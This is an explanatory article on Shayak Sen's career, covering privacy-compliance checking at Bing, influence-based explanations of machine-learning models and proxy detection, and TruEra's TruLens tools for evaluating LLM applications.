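# Shayak Sen's career: from a Carnegie Mellon PhD to TruEra and Snowflake

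## Education and early privacy work, to 2014

Shayak Sen is a computer scientist who works on methods for explaining how automated systems reach their outputs and for testing whether people can rely on those outputs. As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, Sen was the lead student author of a 2014 paper on checking whether Microsoft's search engine, Bing, complied with its own privacy policy. Sen's dissertation, *Influence-directed Explanations for Machine Learning*, appeared in 2018. Sen then co-founded TruEra, which made software for testing and monitoring AI models, and became its chief technology officer; The Org, a directory of company staff, gives May 2019 as the starting date. The data company Snowflake acquired TruEra in 2024. Sen is a senior engineering manager there, according to Snowflake's author page.

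Sen holds a bachelor's degree in computer science from the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, and at one time built machine-learning models for algorithmic trading, in which programs place buy and sell orders automatically. In an undated biography of Sen, its co-founder, TruEra traces Sen's interest in trustworthy models to that trading work. TruEra says the work began "10 years ago" but does not name a firm. Sen joined TruEra in 2019, so the work began in about 2009 at the earliest.

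By May 2014 Sen was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon. The Accountable Systems Lab, which lists Sen among its PhD students, aimed to make complex systems accountable for their behaviour, especially in privacy, fairness and security. Its director, Anupam Datta, became Sen's closest collaborator and later co-founded TruEra. Datta's name appears on every item in dblp's list of Sen's publications except the dissertation and one other.

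### Basic concepts

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer. Developers train the model by running a procedure that adjusts it until its outputs fit many past cases. Each piece of information the model receives about a new case, such as a loan applicant's income or number of missed payments, is an input feature. A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind today's chatbots, is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in response to a prompt.

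People outside the company that runs a model can rarely inspect its workings, but they may have black-box access, meaning they can choose the inputs and see only the outputs. An auditor with such access to a lender's model could submit the same application twice, changing only the income, and compare the results.

Explaining a decision means identifying what led a model to a particular output, such as which features caused it to turn down an applicant. Datta, Sen and Zick address this problem in fields such as credit, insurance and policing in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016). Evaluating a system, by contrast, means measuring how well it performs over many cases, for instance how many of the borrowers it approved repaid their loans. A model could predict repayment accurately while relying on information that the lender has no right to use, so Sen's dissertation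 aims to verify that systems make the right decisions "for justifiable reasons".

The Bing project dealt with the simpler question of where a piece of personal data goes after a company collects it. The researchers could analyse the source code instead of treating the system as a black box, but the amount of code made this difficult.

### Privacy promises and source code

Companies in the United States must disclose how they collect and use personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise a company that breaks its stated policy. *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems* (2014), by Sen, Guha and colleagues, describes how large companies try to comply, largely through meetings. Lawyers write the policy in general terms, "privacy champions" in the product groups work out what it means for each product, developers write the code, and auditors periodically ask whether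 the code still complies. A single step sometimes takes weeks. One term in the policy, such as "IP address", may correspond to thousands of data stores under different names.

Their running example is the promise that "full IP address will not be used for advertising". An IP address is a number that identifies a device's connection to the internet and indicates roughly where the device is. In the example, an advertising team uses it to infer a user's location and adjusts its bids in ad auctions accordingly. A privacy champion who hears of this can tell the team to drop the last part of the address, which makes the location estimate only slightly less accurate. An auditor later has to check that the truncating code is still in place.

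Sen and Datta at Carnegie Mellon wrote the paper with Saikat Guha, Sriram Rajamani, Janice Tsai and Jeannette Wing at Microsoft. The system's two main parts were Grok, a data inventory, and Legalease, a language for writing policies. According to Carnegie Mellon University's press release *Carnegie Mellon, Microsoft Research Automate Privacy Compliance for Big Data Systems* (2014), Microsoft Research had already developed Grok, and Bing had deployed it the year before, but writing policies for it was cumbersome. Legalease, which solved this problem, came out of Sen's internship at Microsoft Research India and the collaboration that followed.

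### Legalease: from an English sentence to a rule

Legalease is a small language for people who know the policy and do not program. A policy consists of nested clauses that alternate between ALLOW and DENY, each making an exception to the clause around it. Many privacy laws and company policies already have this shape, including HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. In Legalease the advertising promise becomes:

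```
DENY  DataType IPAddress
      UseForPurpose Advertising
EXCEPT
      ALLOW DataType IPAddress:Truncated
```

The outer clause bars advertising programs from using IP addresses, and the exception allows the shortened form. The word after the colon gives the state of the data. Other possible states include encrypted and expired.

The exception works only if privacy staff specify that a truncated address is a less sensitive form of an IP address. They specify such relationships by arranging terms in a lattice, a mathematical ordering from the specific to the general. The symbol ≤ means "falls under", so the lattice contains IPAddress:Truncated ≤ IPAddress. It also contains IPAddress ≤ Location, so a rule about location data covers IP addresses without naming them. Separate lattices order program purposes, storage locations and staff roles.

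Checking compares each clause with a program's labels, which describe the program's purpose and the data that reaches it. A DENY clause applies when every term in it overlaps with some label on the program, and it blocks the program unless an exception permits the use. The test for an ALLOW clause is stricter because every label under consideration must fall under a term in the clause.

An advertising program that reads full IP addresses, for example, has the labels IPAddress and Advertising, so the DENY clause applies. The exception does not apply because a full address does not fall under IPAddress:Truncated, so the checker reports a violation. If the developers truncate the address before the program receives it, the label changes to IPAddress:Truncated and the exception permits the use. A program that reads full addresses to detect abuse also passes, because the clause covers only advertising.

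The same test applies to promises not to combine two kinds of data. A DENY clause that lists both IPAddress and AccountID blocks a program that receives both, but not a program that receives only one.

Sen and colleagues proved that a Legalease policy always gives exactly one verdict on a program, and that relaxing a clause never makes the policy forbid something it previously allowed. These guarantees are useful in a company where different teams own different sentences of the policy. An exception changes only the clause that encloses it, so a team can revise its own sentence without working through the logic of the others.

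### Grok: finding the data

All of this requires labels, which Bing's code did not have, and asking thousands of developers to add them was not feasible. Grok therefore builds a graph whose nodes are files, programs and people and whose arrows show how data moves between them. It infers most of the labels and assigns each a confidence level.

Grok begins with the logs of Bing's computing cluster, which record who ran each job and which files the job read or wrote. It infers a job's purpose from the team of the person who ran it, though with low confidence. To identify the type of data, it matches the names of columns and variables against a list of patterns, so it labels a column named ClientIP as IPAddress. One person spent a week compiling the list from about 150,000 names. Most of its entries, around 2,500, cancel false matches such as emailProvider, which contains the word "email" but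 holds no email address.

Grok then copies the labels along the arrows. If a program reads ClientIP and writes a new file, the affected columns of that file inherit the label, and so do the programs that read them. Some functions change the label. For example, calling a function named Encrypt turns IPAddress into IPAddress:Encrypted. In a general-purpose programming language, this copying could soon mark nearly everything as sensitive. Bing's data programs used a restricted language with no shared global state and no data-dependent loops, which limited how far the labels spread.

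The system can check the advertising promise without a meeting. Grok labels the ClientIP column, follows it into a job that the advertising team runs, and passes the job's labels to the checker, which compares them with the Legalease clause. The checker lists possible violations, ranked by confidence in the labels involved, and auditors then follow these up with the developers.

### The system in operation

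A team of five set up the system, which processed about 77,000 jobs from more than 300 units of the company on an average day. The jobs contained 1.1 million unique lines of code, 21 per cent of which changed from one day to the next, and drew on tables in 32 million files. Building the detailed graph took 20 minutes. Labelling it, tracing four weeks of data use and checking the policy took another 10.

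At that speed, privacy staff could also test a rule before adopting it to see which programs it would affect. Datta saw a larger benefit in this, telling Carnegie Mellon University that companies sometimes want a stricter policy but hesitate because they cannot be sure of complying with it.

The labels were less complete. In a simulation on Bing's real graph, name-matching alone raised coverage only in proportion to the share of names that the patterns got right. Copying labels through the graph did better, since correct labels for the largest tenth of its connected clusters covered half of it. Asking developers to check labels improved coverage most. Grok identified the source files whose labels would spread furthest, and 12 developer teams checked an average of 18 nodes each. Together with annotations on 182 lines of code, their checks raised the coverage of accurate labels to 60 per cent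 of the graph. For the other 40 per cent, the policy check had only an unconfirmed label or none at all.

To find out whether the intended users could write Legalease, the researchers ran an online survey of 12 Microsoft employees, most of them privacy champions. The participants rated their coding experience at 2.25 on average, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (expert). They spent an average of 2.4 minutes reading one page of instructions and 14.3 minutes translating nine clauses of a published privacy policy into Legalease. Their answers averaged 4.65 out of 5 for correctness, and they found the task neither easy nor hard.

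That is good evidence that a non-programmer can pick up the notation quickly, but weaker evidence about the job as a whole. The sample was small and came from one company's mailing list, nobody tested a rival language for comparison, and the survey supplied the terms participants used in their clauses. Someone at Bing still had to decide which terms the lattice should contain and what fell under each.

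Sen and colleagues also encoded the October 2013 versions of Bing's and Google's published promises about stored data, which showed that the language could express more than one company's policy. They ran the checker only at Bing.

The paper was one of two winners of the best student paper award at the 2014 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, according to a Carnegie Mellon notice that beSpacific reposted. IEEE's award slides, *Oakland14 best papers* (2014), list it among the winners, but the symposium's awards page lists only the other student paper. Datta, a co-author, writes on a Carnegie Mellon University web page that Microsoft developed the work further and made it a foundation of its tools for complying with the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law.

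### Limits

The system could not check some promises, such as those about managing cookies or using secure connections, and it could handle only simple rules about time. To enforce a deletion date, Grok determined when a piece of data had first appeared and flagged any use of it starting two weeks before the deadline. Grok could detect only one of the three methods available to developers for deleting data, so an auditor needed to follow up on a flag to find out whether anyone had broken the rule.

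When a program called a custom function, Grok also cautiously assumed that every input affected every output, which produces false alarms. The number of real violations it missed is unknown because there was no independent record of the correct labels to compare against. Sen and colleagues concede that the guarantees are weak against developers who deliberately mislead it. Much of the labelling starts from names, so a column of IP addresses with a misleading name could go undetected unless another label or a manual check exposed it.

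The most serious gap is that Grok follows data with a sensitive label and cannot detect a sensitive fact that a program infers from harmless-looking data, unless someone has labelled that data too. Datta's slides at the University of California give an example from outside Bing, in which a program receives purchases of scent-free lotion and prenatal vitamins and may use them to decide who gets diaper coupons. Such a system might have no column that mentions pregnancy, so a rule against using pregnancy status for advertising would find nothing to match, and the program would pass. Sen and colleagues suggest grouping data types in the lattice when one can reasonably be inferred from another, but this helps only with inferences that someone has anticipated. Sen's later doctoral research on proxy use instead looked for such inferences inside the program, in intermediate results that strongly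 predict protected information and affect the decision.

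## Doctoral research on explaining automated decisions, 2014 to 2018

After the Bing project, Sen's research turned from tracking where personal data goes to measuring how much it affects decisions. Grok could show that a feature reached a program, but a model may receive dozens of features and rely on only a few. With Datta and Yair Zick, then a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon, Sen developed Quantitative Input Influence (QII), a family of measures of how much each input contributes to a system's decisions, which they published in 2016. QII needs only black-box access to the system and a sample of the data it operates on.

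### Measuring the influence of one input

An analyst first chooses a quantity of interest, Q, which is the property of the system's behaviour that needs explaining. It could be one applicant's result, the approval rate for a group, or the gap between two groups' approval rates. The analyst calculates Q on the real data, then replaces one input, i, with a value drawn at random from the population, leaves every other input alone, and calculates Q again. The influence of the input is the difference:

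ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

X stands for the original inputs, and X₋ᵢUᵢ for the same inputs with i replaced by the random draw.

Datta and colleagues illustrate this with a moving company that uses an automated system to help choose whom to hire. The system's inputs include each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights, and it approves 20 per cent of the women. An analyst gives every woman a randomly drawn gender, and the number approved stays the same, so gender has no influence on the women's approval rate. When the analyst randomises lifting ability instead, hiring of women rises by 20 per cent. The formula gives a negative number because the approval rate went up, but its size shows that the system relies on lifting ability.

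Men in the example lift more on average, so gender correlates with hiring whether or not the system uses it. Replacing one input with a randomly drawn value breaks its link with the others. The difference between using gender and using lifting ability also matters legally, because an employer may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity. Sen explained the idea more simply in a Carnegie Mellon press release, *Transparency reports make AI decision-making accountable* (2016), as keeping a single applicant's lifting ability fixed, varying gender and seeing whether the decision changes.

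### When no single input matters

Changing one input at a time can miss influence altogether. For example, suppose a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, approves only people who are both old and on a high income. It rejects a young person on a low income. Changing only the person's age or only their income would not change the decision, so each input has a measured influence of zero, even though the decision depends entirely on those two inputs.

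The remedy is to replace several inputs at once. Suppose that half the population is old, half has a high income, and the two are independent. Replacing both of the applicant's inputs produces an old, high-income person with probability 0.5 × 0.5, so the joint influence of age and income, which is the probability that the decision flips, is 0.25.

To divide this figure between the two inputs, QII uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each input with its average contribution over every order in which inputs can be added. With two inputs there are two orders:

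| Order of replacement | Added by age | Added by income |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then income | 0 | 0.25 |
| Income, then age | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Lloyd Shapley devised the rule for dividing money that a group of players earns together, and political scientists use it to measure voting power. In the press release, Zick drew a comparison with American presidential elections, in which California has influence because it has many voters and Pennsylvania because it often swings between parties.

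Datta and colleagues justified the Shapley value with a theorem showing that it is the only way of assigning credit that meets three conditions. Inputs with identical effects must receive equal credit, the credits must add up to the joint influence of all the inputs, and an input whose contributions are consistently larger in one setting than in another must receive more credit in the first setting. They preferred this argument to Shapley's original one, which relies on an additivity condition that they thought made little sense for explaining decisions.

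Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, since 13 inputs can be ordered in more than six billion ways, so the researchers estimated the values from random samples. A report on one individual took about 7 seconds for logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted inputs, and about 42 minutes for a kernel support vector machine, which is much slower to query.

### Tests on income and arrest data

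The experiments used two public datasets. The researchers trained classifiers on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and on data from a long-running survey of Americans born between 1980 and 1984 to predict whether a person had a history of arrests. The classifiers were stand-ins for credit and policing systems, and nobody used them to make real decisions.

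The problem with single inputs was common in the census data. For more than half of the 19,537 people examined, no input had any influence by itself.

To compare QII with correlation, the researchers trained each classifier twice, once with gender as an input and once without it. For logistic regression on income, removing gender cut its QII from 0.036 to 0, because an input that a model never receives has zero QII by definition. Gender's correlation with the predicted outcome barely changed, from 0.218 to 0.215, so an auditor who looked only at correlation could not have told the two models apart. For one classifier on the arrest data, the correlation rose when they removed gender.

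In another test, the researchers introduced a known amount of discrimination. They assigned people random ZIP codes, then made a chosen fraction of those codes discriminatory, so that every member of the protected group assigned to one received a negative result. On the income data, the measured influence of gender rose almost linearly with the fraction of discriminatory ZIP codes.

The researchers also produced reports on individuals. One, called Mr. X, was 23, unmarried and born in Vietnam, and had left school after the 11th grade. The classifier placed him in the low-income group even though he had capital gains of $14,344 and only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above $10,000 belonged to that group. In his report, marital status, family relationship and education weighed most heavily towards the low-income result, rather than ethnicity or country of origin, as he might have suspected.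 The report on Mr. Z, from the arrest data, was more troubling. He was a Black man with no history of drug use or smoking, but the classifier predicted that he had been arrested, and the most influential inputs were his race, birth year and gender.

Publishing such figures can reveal something about the people in the dataset. The usual protection is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to hide whether any one person's record was included. Most QII measures average over the whole dataset and need very little noise. Measuring the gap between a group and everyone else requires more noise when the group is small, because each member has a larger effect on the result, so an audit for racial disparity is least reliable for the smallest minorities. Datta and colleagues considered a figure useless if the noise exceeded 0.005. The chance of that was negligible for the 10,771 women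 in the census data, but 8 per cent for the 311 people recorded as American Indian or Eskimo and 13 per cent for the 271 listed under "other" races.

### Proxy use: inferences inside a program

Removing gender from the income model did not remove the gender gap in its predictions, because other inputs carried much of the same information. QII could show which inputs contributed to the gap, but not whether the model had combined several of them into a stand-in for gender. Similarly, the Bing checker could not detect inferences from unlabelled data.

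Sen and four Carnegie Mellon colleagues took up this problem in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson et al., 2017). They called the use of such a stand-in "proxy use" and looked for it in a program's intermediate results.

Their main example is again the retailer that can infer pregnancy from purchases of prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion, this time with a program that chooses who sees adverts for baby products. Purchases of alcohol and camping gear suggest that a customer is not pregnant. A program that looks for vitamins and lotion together is in effect testing for pregnancy, but one that looks for some unrelated mixture of products is not, even though the retailer could have inferred pregnancy from the same purchase history.

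The difficult case is a retailer that hides its use of pregnancy to target adverts. It identifies pregnant customers from their purchases and sends them adverts, but also sends the adverts to customers who are not pregnant and rarely look at adverts. The extra adverts cost it little and cancel out the statistical link between pregnancy and receiving one. Checking the program's outputs for such a link would not reveal that the code still tests for pregnancy.

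The definition therefore splits a program into two parts, an intermediate calculation and the rest of the program that uses its result. It then sets two thresholds, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Association, ε, is how closely the intermediate result X matches the protected information Z. The measure is 1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X, Z), where H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the total uncertainty about the pair. A perfect proxy scores 1 and an unrelated result scores 0.
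- Influence, δ, is the QII of the intermediate result. It is the probability that the final decision changes when the result is replaced with the one for a randomly chosen person.

A program has proxy use if some intermediate result passes both thresholds. The association has to run in both directions, because otherwise the definition would cover almost every model. For example, a full purchase history may predict pregnancy, but pregnancy does not predict a full purchase history, so the history as a whole is not a proxy. The test for vitamins and lotion is a proxy because it and pregnancy each predict the other.

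This definition depends on how the program is written as well as on what it does. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based on behaviour alone can satisfy four basic requirements. Two of these are that a program that uses protected information directly always meets the definition, and that one whose inputs are all unrelated to that information never does. Auditors therefore need the model itself, not just the black-box access that is enough for QII.

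### Detection, judgement and repair

The detection algorithm measures the association and influence of every part of a program that could serve as an intermediate calculation. It returns each part that passes the thresholds, so a person can see exactly where the proxy is. The researchers proved that it finds every proxy that meets their definition, but the number of parts to check can grow exponentially with the size of a model, as it does for logistic regression.

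People then decide whether each use is acceptable. In a model that predicted school grades, weekly study time below a certain level was a proxy for alcohol use. The researchers judged this acceptable because study time is clearly relevant to grades. They were more concerned by a model for advertising contraceptives, trained on a 1987 survey in Indonesia, in which a low level of education was a proxy for religion. In a large company, a privacy team that includes lawyers, ethicists and engineers might make these decisions.

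If the team rejects a proxy, the repair algorithm replaces part of the calculation with a constant. It tests the possible replacements near the proxy, keeps those that bring association or influence below the threshold, and selects the one that reduces accuracy least. It repeats this until no rejected proxy remains.

The census data showed why deleting a suspicious input is not enough. The researchers trained a decision tree, a model made of successive yes-or-no questions, to predict income without marital status. The model used family relationship instead, which was nearly equivalent. When they removed that and retrained the model, it combined age, sex and capital losses into a new, weaker proxy for marital status. Removing all three inputs might have made the predictions less accurate. The repair algorithm removed the proxy and left most of the tree unchanged.

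In a further test, the researchers inserted a proxy for alcohol use at random positions in a decision tree that predicted grades, and the algorithm found it every time. After repair, the share of predictions that matched the original model fell in proportion to the proxy's influence. The test did not measure how accurately the repaired model predicted grades.

The method assumes that the company is honest and does not try to evade it. It also needs data on the protected information, so an auditor looking for proxies for pregnancy may first have to infer who is pregnant. Datta and colleagues defend making such inferences because the auditor's purpose is different. The algorithm can also miss many weak proxies that are powerful only in combination, and it could not handle deep neural networks because they would be far too large when written out as programs of this kind.

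### The dissertation and image networks

Sen brought these lines of work together in a dissertation, *Influence-directed Explanations for Machine Learning* (technical report CMU-CS-18-107). Carnegie Mellon's record is dated 10 May 2018, but dblp lists the work under 2021.

The dissertation identifies two obstacles to explaining a model. Models combine many inputs at once, and they can infer information they were not given. Sen's approach was to find which factors influenced an outcome and then work out what those factors meant. The second step is often easy in a lending model, because an input called "income" needs no interpretation. It is harder with photographs, where a single pixel means very little, so the dissertation includes a study of convolutional neural networks, which recognise images by detecting patterns in small regions and combining them into larger ones.

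Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, describe the method. Klas Leino was the first author, and Datta, Matt Fredrikson and Linyi Li were the others. They cut a network in two at a chosen layer. The first part, h, turns an image x into the activity levels of the units in that layer, and the second part, g, turns those levels into the quantity of interest. The influence of unit j is:

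χⱼ = ∫ (∂g/∂zⱼ at h(x)) P(x) dx

The derivative ∂g/∂zⱼ is the rate at which the quantity g changes when zⱼ, the activity of unit j, changes slightly. The integral averages that rate over a distribution of images, P, which may be a single photograph or all the photographs of one class. Unlike QII, which replaces a value outright, this measure uses tiny changes.

After finding the most influential units, the researchers traced which pixels affected them and highlighted those parts of the picture. They tried this on VGG16, a network that classifies photographs. For a photograph of a sports car, the two units with the most influence on the "sports car" score responded to a wheel and the side of the car, which many kinds of car have. When the researchers changed the quantity of interest to the "sports car" score minus the "convertible" score, the most influential unit responded to the hard top,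 the feature that distinguishes the two.

To check that such units mattered across a whole class, the researchers built what they called experts. They kept only the most influential of the 4,096 units in one layer, switched off the rest, and asked whether the reduced network could still recognise the class. For comparison, they built other experts from the units that were most active. The figures are the share of each class's images that each version recognised:

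| Class | Full network | Expert chosen by influence | Expert chosen by activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

None of the versions wrongly assigned an image to the class. When units were chosen by influence, the best experts used less than a quarter of them, and as few as 1 per cent could match the full network. When units were chosen by activity, the experts needed at least half of them. This is good evidence that a unit can be very active without contributing much to the result.

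The comparison with the full network is less impressive than it looks because the researchers tried many sizes of expert and reported the best, and each expert had to recognise only one class. The comparison between influence and activity is fairer because both kinds of expert had the same advantages, but it covers only five classes.

### Objections to Shapley-based explanations

One of the main criticisms of QII came from a paper that Zick co-wrote, *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017) object that methods of this kind need access to the classifier and may have to run it on "nonsensical data points". For example, if a hospital's records include a pregnancy field, randomly replacing the sex of some patients will produce records of pregnant men. The model's training data contained no such cases, so its output for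 them may reveal little about how it classifies real patients.

Their alternative explains one person's result using only the dataset, without querying the model. It compares everyone else who got the same result with those who got the opposite one, and credits each feature according to how the two groups differ. The weight given to each person can depend on how similar they are to the person in question. This avoids impossible patients but loses the advantage QII had in the moving company example. If gender and lifting ability are perfectly correlated in the data, the data alone cannot show which one the system uses, whereas QII tests this by creating unusual combinations of the two.

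The measure for image networks avoids unrealistic inputs differently, by taking derivatives at real images. It therefore meets Leino and colleagues' requirement that an influence measure depend only on a network's behaviour on images from the chosen distribution. They set this requirement because a network's behaviour elsewhere is unpredictable. Derivatives would not work for the age-and-income classifier, because a tiny change in an input almost never alters the decision, so the derivative is zero nearly everywhere.

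Critics have also disputed how to divide credit for an output among the factors behind it. In 2016 Datta, Sen and Zick supported the Shapley value partly because its shares add up to the total influence. Two years later Leino, Sen and their co-authors rejected a similar requirement that influences add up to the change in a network's output. They argued that measuring how sensitive an output is to a factor differs from dividing the output among factors, and that even in game theory the right way to divide credit depends on how independent the players are. Datta, Sen and Zick had already called the Shapley value one of many reasonable choices in 2016, and had noted that it takes no account of which changes are possible or desirable.

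That matters to anyone who wants to reverse a decision. In the age-and-income example, the young applicant would learn that income and age each had a share of 0.125. Income does play a part, but the applicant could conclude that a pay rise would help, when no income would be high enough until they were older. A list of the combinations that would alter the result is more useful to someone who needs to know what to change.

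Newer software has not removed the problem of unrealistic inputs, because the problem is one of logic. In 2026, as in 2016, an analyst with two closely linked features must either test combinations that rarely or never occur or accept that the data may not separate the two. The better choice depends on whether the analyst is asking about the model's internal rule or its treatment of real people. Sen returned to the choice of explanation framework in a 2025 article.

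## Co-founder and chief technology officer of TruEra, 2019 to 2024

In late 2017, before finishing the dissertation, Sen began discussing the explanation research with people in industry. Sen and Datta continued these conversations for more than a year, according to insideHPC's *Genesis of a Model Intelligence Platform*, and Datta recalled that companies had come to see explanation and unfair bias as pressing problems. In late 2018 a mutual friend introduced them to Will Uppington, an early member of the software company Bloomreach. Business users there had demanded reasons for unexpected predictions, but the available tools could not supply them.

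The three formed a company in early 2019. They first called it AI Lens, then Truera, later styled TruEra. Uppington was chief executive, Datta was president and chief scientist, and Sen was chief technology officer.

TruEra traces its origins to 2014, when the research began at Carnegie Mellon, before the company existed. Its account also mentions the discovery of gender bias in online advertising, which comes from a study that Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta published in 2015 without Sen. They found that Google showed an advert for help with getting highly paid jobs more often to simulated men than to simulated women.

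### Software for predictive models

The company launched publicly in August 2020 with a product for predictive models, such as those that banks use to assess borrowers. Its software explained individual predictions, tested models for stability and fairness as well as accuracy, and watched for drift, which occurs when live data stops resembling the data the model learned from. Drift was a particular worry because the pandemic had changed how people behaved. In its launch announcement, published by insideHPC as *Truera Launches Model Intelligence Platform to Solve Machine Learning’s Black Box Problem* (2020), the company claimed that competing explanation tools were less accurate and much slower, but gave no measurements.

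The explanation component came most directly from the doctoral research. It used sensitivity analysis, the family of methods that includes QII. TruEra says in *Limiting yourself to OSS SHAP for ML Observability* that its founders' method for estimating Shapley values predates SHAP, a popular open-source tool for the same job. QII appeared in 2016 and the SHAP paper in 2017, which supports the claim. TruEra nevertheless built an extension that let SHAP users send their results to its platform after two small changes to their code. It was selling them the software around the explanations, including tools for comparing models and tracing the causes of errors and drift.

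Greylock led a first funding round of $5.1 million in 2020. That December, Truera (2020) announced a $12 million round led by Wing VC. Menlo Ventures led a $25 million round in March 2022, which brought the total to $42.3 million, and a later investment by Hewlett Packard Enterprise raised it above $45 million, according to Pipeline's *HPE Invests in AI Quality Leader TruEra*.

Standard Chartered, an international bank, ran a pilot soon after the company formed and was still a customer at the public launch. Belcorp, a cosmetics company based in Peru, chose TruEra in 2021 to check its supply-chain models. In TruEra's *Series B round led by Menlo Ventures* (2022), Uppington said that revenue had grown more than fivefold in 12 months and that its staff had tripled. The announcement omits the starting figures, and the customers' endorsements don't include measurements of how much their models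 improved.

Sen worked on both research and product at TruEra. The company listed Sen on its research team, and Sen wrote or co-wrote several of the articles introducing its software to developers.

### The first TruLens

TruEra released TruLens in August 2021 as an open-source library for explaining neural networks. According to TruEra (2021), some of its key ideas came from the study of image networks that Sen had written with Leino and others at Carnegie Mellon. The library could show which visual concepts a network's units had learned and included explanation methods from other research groups. It worked with three of the main systems for building neural networks, so developers did not need a separate tool for each.

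In the announcement, Sen said that highly publicised errors and possible misuse had made consumers wary of models that recognise images and text. Sen also pointed to the European Commission's recent proposals on AI and saw "a huge need for explainability" in such models. *Exploring Conceptual Soundness with TruLens* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2022) describes a demonstration of the software at NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference. Sen was one of the demonstration's seven authors.

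### From explaining models to scoring their answers

After ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, developers were building applications on other companies' LLMs, and Sen's earlier methods did not transfer well to these models. TruEra's *What's Missing to Evaluate Foundation Models at Scale*, which Sen co-wrote, gives two reasons. The models were enormous, and outside developers could often reach them only through a restricted interface, which made it impossible to calculate gradients, the rates of change that the image-network method relied on. The restricted interface does not rule out QII, a black-box method, but QII queries a model many times for each explanation, and LLM queries cost money.

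The article proposes scoring what the model writes instead. A feedback function is a program that scores an application's input, output or intermediate result on one quality, such as relevance or toxicity. It can be a simple rule, a small classifier trained on people's ratings, or an LLM judge, which is an LLM instructed to grade another AI system's work.

In a small demonstration, Sen and his co-authors asked three OpenAI models how to tell whether an LLM is hallucinating, or making things up, in live use. One reply was that the LLM might be "feeling of cool and dry conditions", another was that it might have a mental disorder, and the third was to monitor its performance. A fourth model graded the replies for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the third reply scored highest. That result was predictable, but the same procedure could grade thousands of replies that nobody had time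 to read.

One proposed test for unfairness in search systems resembles QII. A developer changes the gender, race or dialect in a document and checks whether the document's ranking changes.

TruEra released TruLens for LLM Applications on 24 May 2023. In its press release, published by AIwire as *TruEra Releases TruLens, Groundbreaking Open Source Testing Software for Large Language Models* (2023), TruEra described it as the first open-source testing software for LLM applications. VentureBeat named Datadog, Arize and Mona Labs as other companies with products for monitoring such applications. The TruLens team later called the first version a "hacked-together addition" to the neural-network library when announcing a redesign.

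Sen was the lead author of the launch article, TruEra's *Evaluate and Track Your LLM Experiments with TruLens*. It tests TruBot, a chatbot that answered questions using the text of TruEra's website. The first version often replied in English to questions in German. TruBot's score for matching the user's language rose from 0.44 to 0.93 after the developers added an instruction to the prompt.

A second fault appeared when someone asked TruBot, "Who is Shayak?" The application retrieved four passages, two about Sen and two about a colleague named Shameek, and its answer mixed up the two people. The feedback function gave high relevance scores to the passages about Sen and low scores to those about Shameek, so the developers could use the scores to filter out the irrelevant passages.

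### Context relevance, groundedness and answer relevance

TruBot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application searches a collection of documents and an LLM writes an answer from the passages found. Either step can go wrong. In TruEra's *Build and Evaluate LLM Apps with LlamaIndex and TruLens*, published in June 2023, Sen and two co-authors describe an application that confidently gave the wrong answer to "Where was the author born?" The answer addressed the question, so its relevance score did not reveal the error. The retrieved passages did not contain the birthplace and were only moderately relevant, which was a sign of the error.

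None of the feedback functions in that example checked whether the passages supported the answer. Groundedness does this. TruEra called groundedness and the two relevance scores the RAG triad. Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics* traces the triad to a talk Sen gave in July 2023, "LLMs: Consider Hallucinatory Unless Proven Otherwise".

| Score | What the judge compares | What a low score suggests |
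|---|---|---|
| Context relevance | Each retrieved passage with the question | The search found the wrong material |
| Groundedness | Each statement in the answer with the retrieved text | The LLM added something unsupported |
| Answer relevance | The answer with the question | The answer missed the point |

To measure groundedness, TruLens splits the answer into statements and drops any that make no factual claim. It then gives the judge each remaining statement with all the retrieved text. The judge has to identify the supporting evidence, or report that there is none, before choosing a score from 0 to 3. TruLens converts the scores to a 0-to-1 scale and averages them.

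Suppose someone asks a library's chatbot, "Can I renew a book online, and how often?" The chatbot retrieves one sentence: "Members can renew books through the website." It answers, "You can renew books online. You can renew each book three times." The retrieved text supports the first statement, which scores 3 out of 3 and counts as 1. Nothing in the text supports the second, which scores 0. Groundedness is the average, (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5.

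If the library does in fact allow three renewals, the answer is correct but still scores 0.5. If the library had stopped online renewals without updating its website, the first statement would be false but still get full marks. TruLens' *The RAG Triad* acknowledges that good scores show that an application is free of hallucination only "up to the limit of its knowledge base".

A developer also needs all three scores because a chatbot can easily do well on any one of them alone. Under the groundedness instructions, "I don't know" gets the highest mark because it makes no unsupported claims. A chatbot that always gave this reply would score perfectly on groundedness but zero on answer relevance.

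Running an LLM judge on every answer can be expensive. According to TruLens' *Stock Feedback Functions*, TruLens therefore also offers a groundedness check that uses a smaller model trained to recognise whether one text supports another. Sen and his co-authors suggested in their article on foundation models that several cheap feedback functions may reveal more than a single expensive one.

### Testing before and after release

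In September 2023 TruEra launched an AI observability platform, software that records, tests and monitors what an AI application does during development and in use. It covered predictive models and LLM applications. In *TruEra AI Observability*, Sen and Datta argue that developers should start observing an application before it goes live. They recommend testing from the first experiments and applying the same criteria before and after release, so that developers can compare a fall in a live score with the earlier results.

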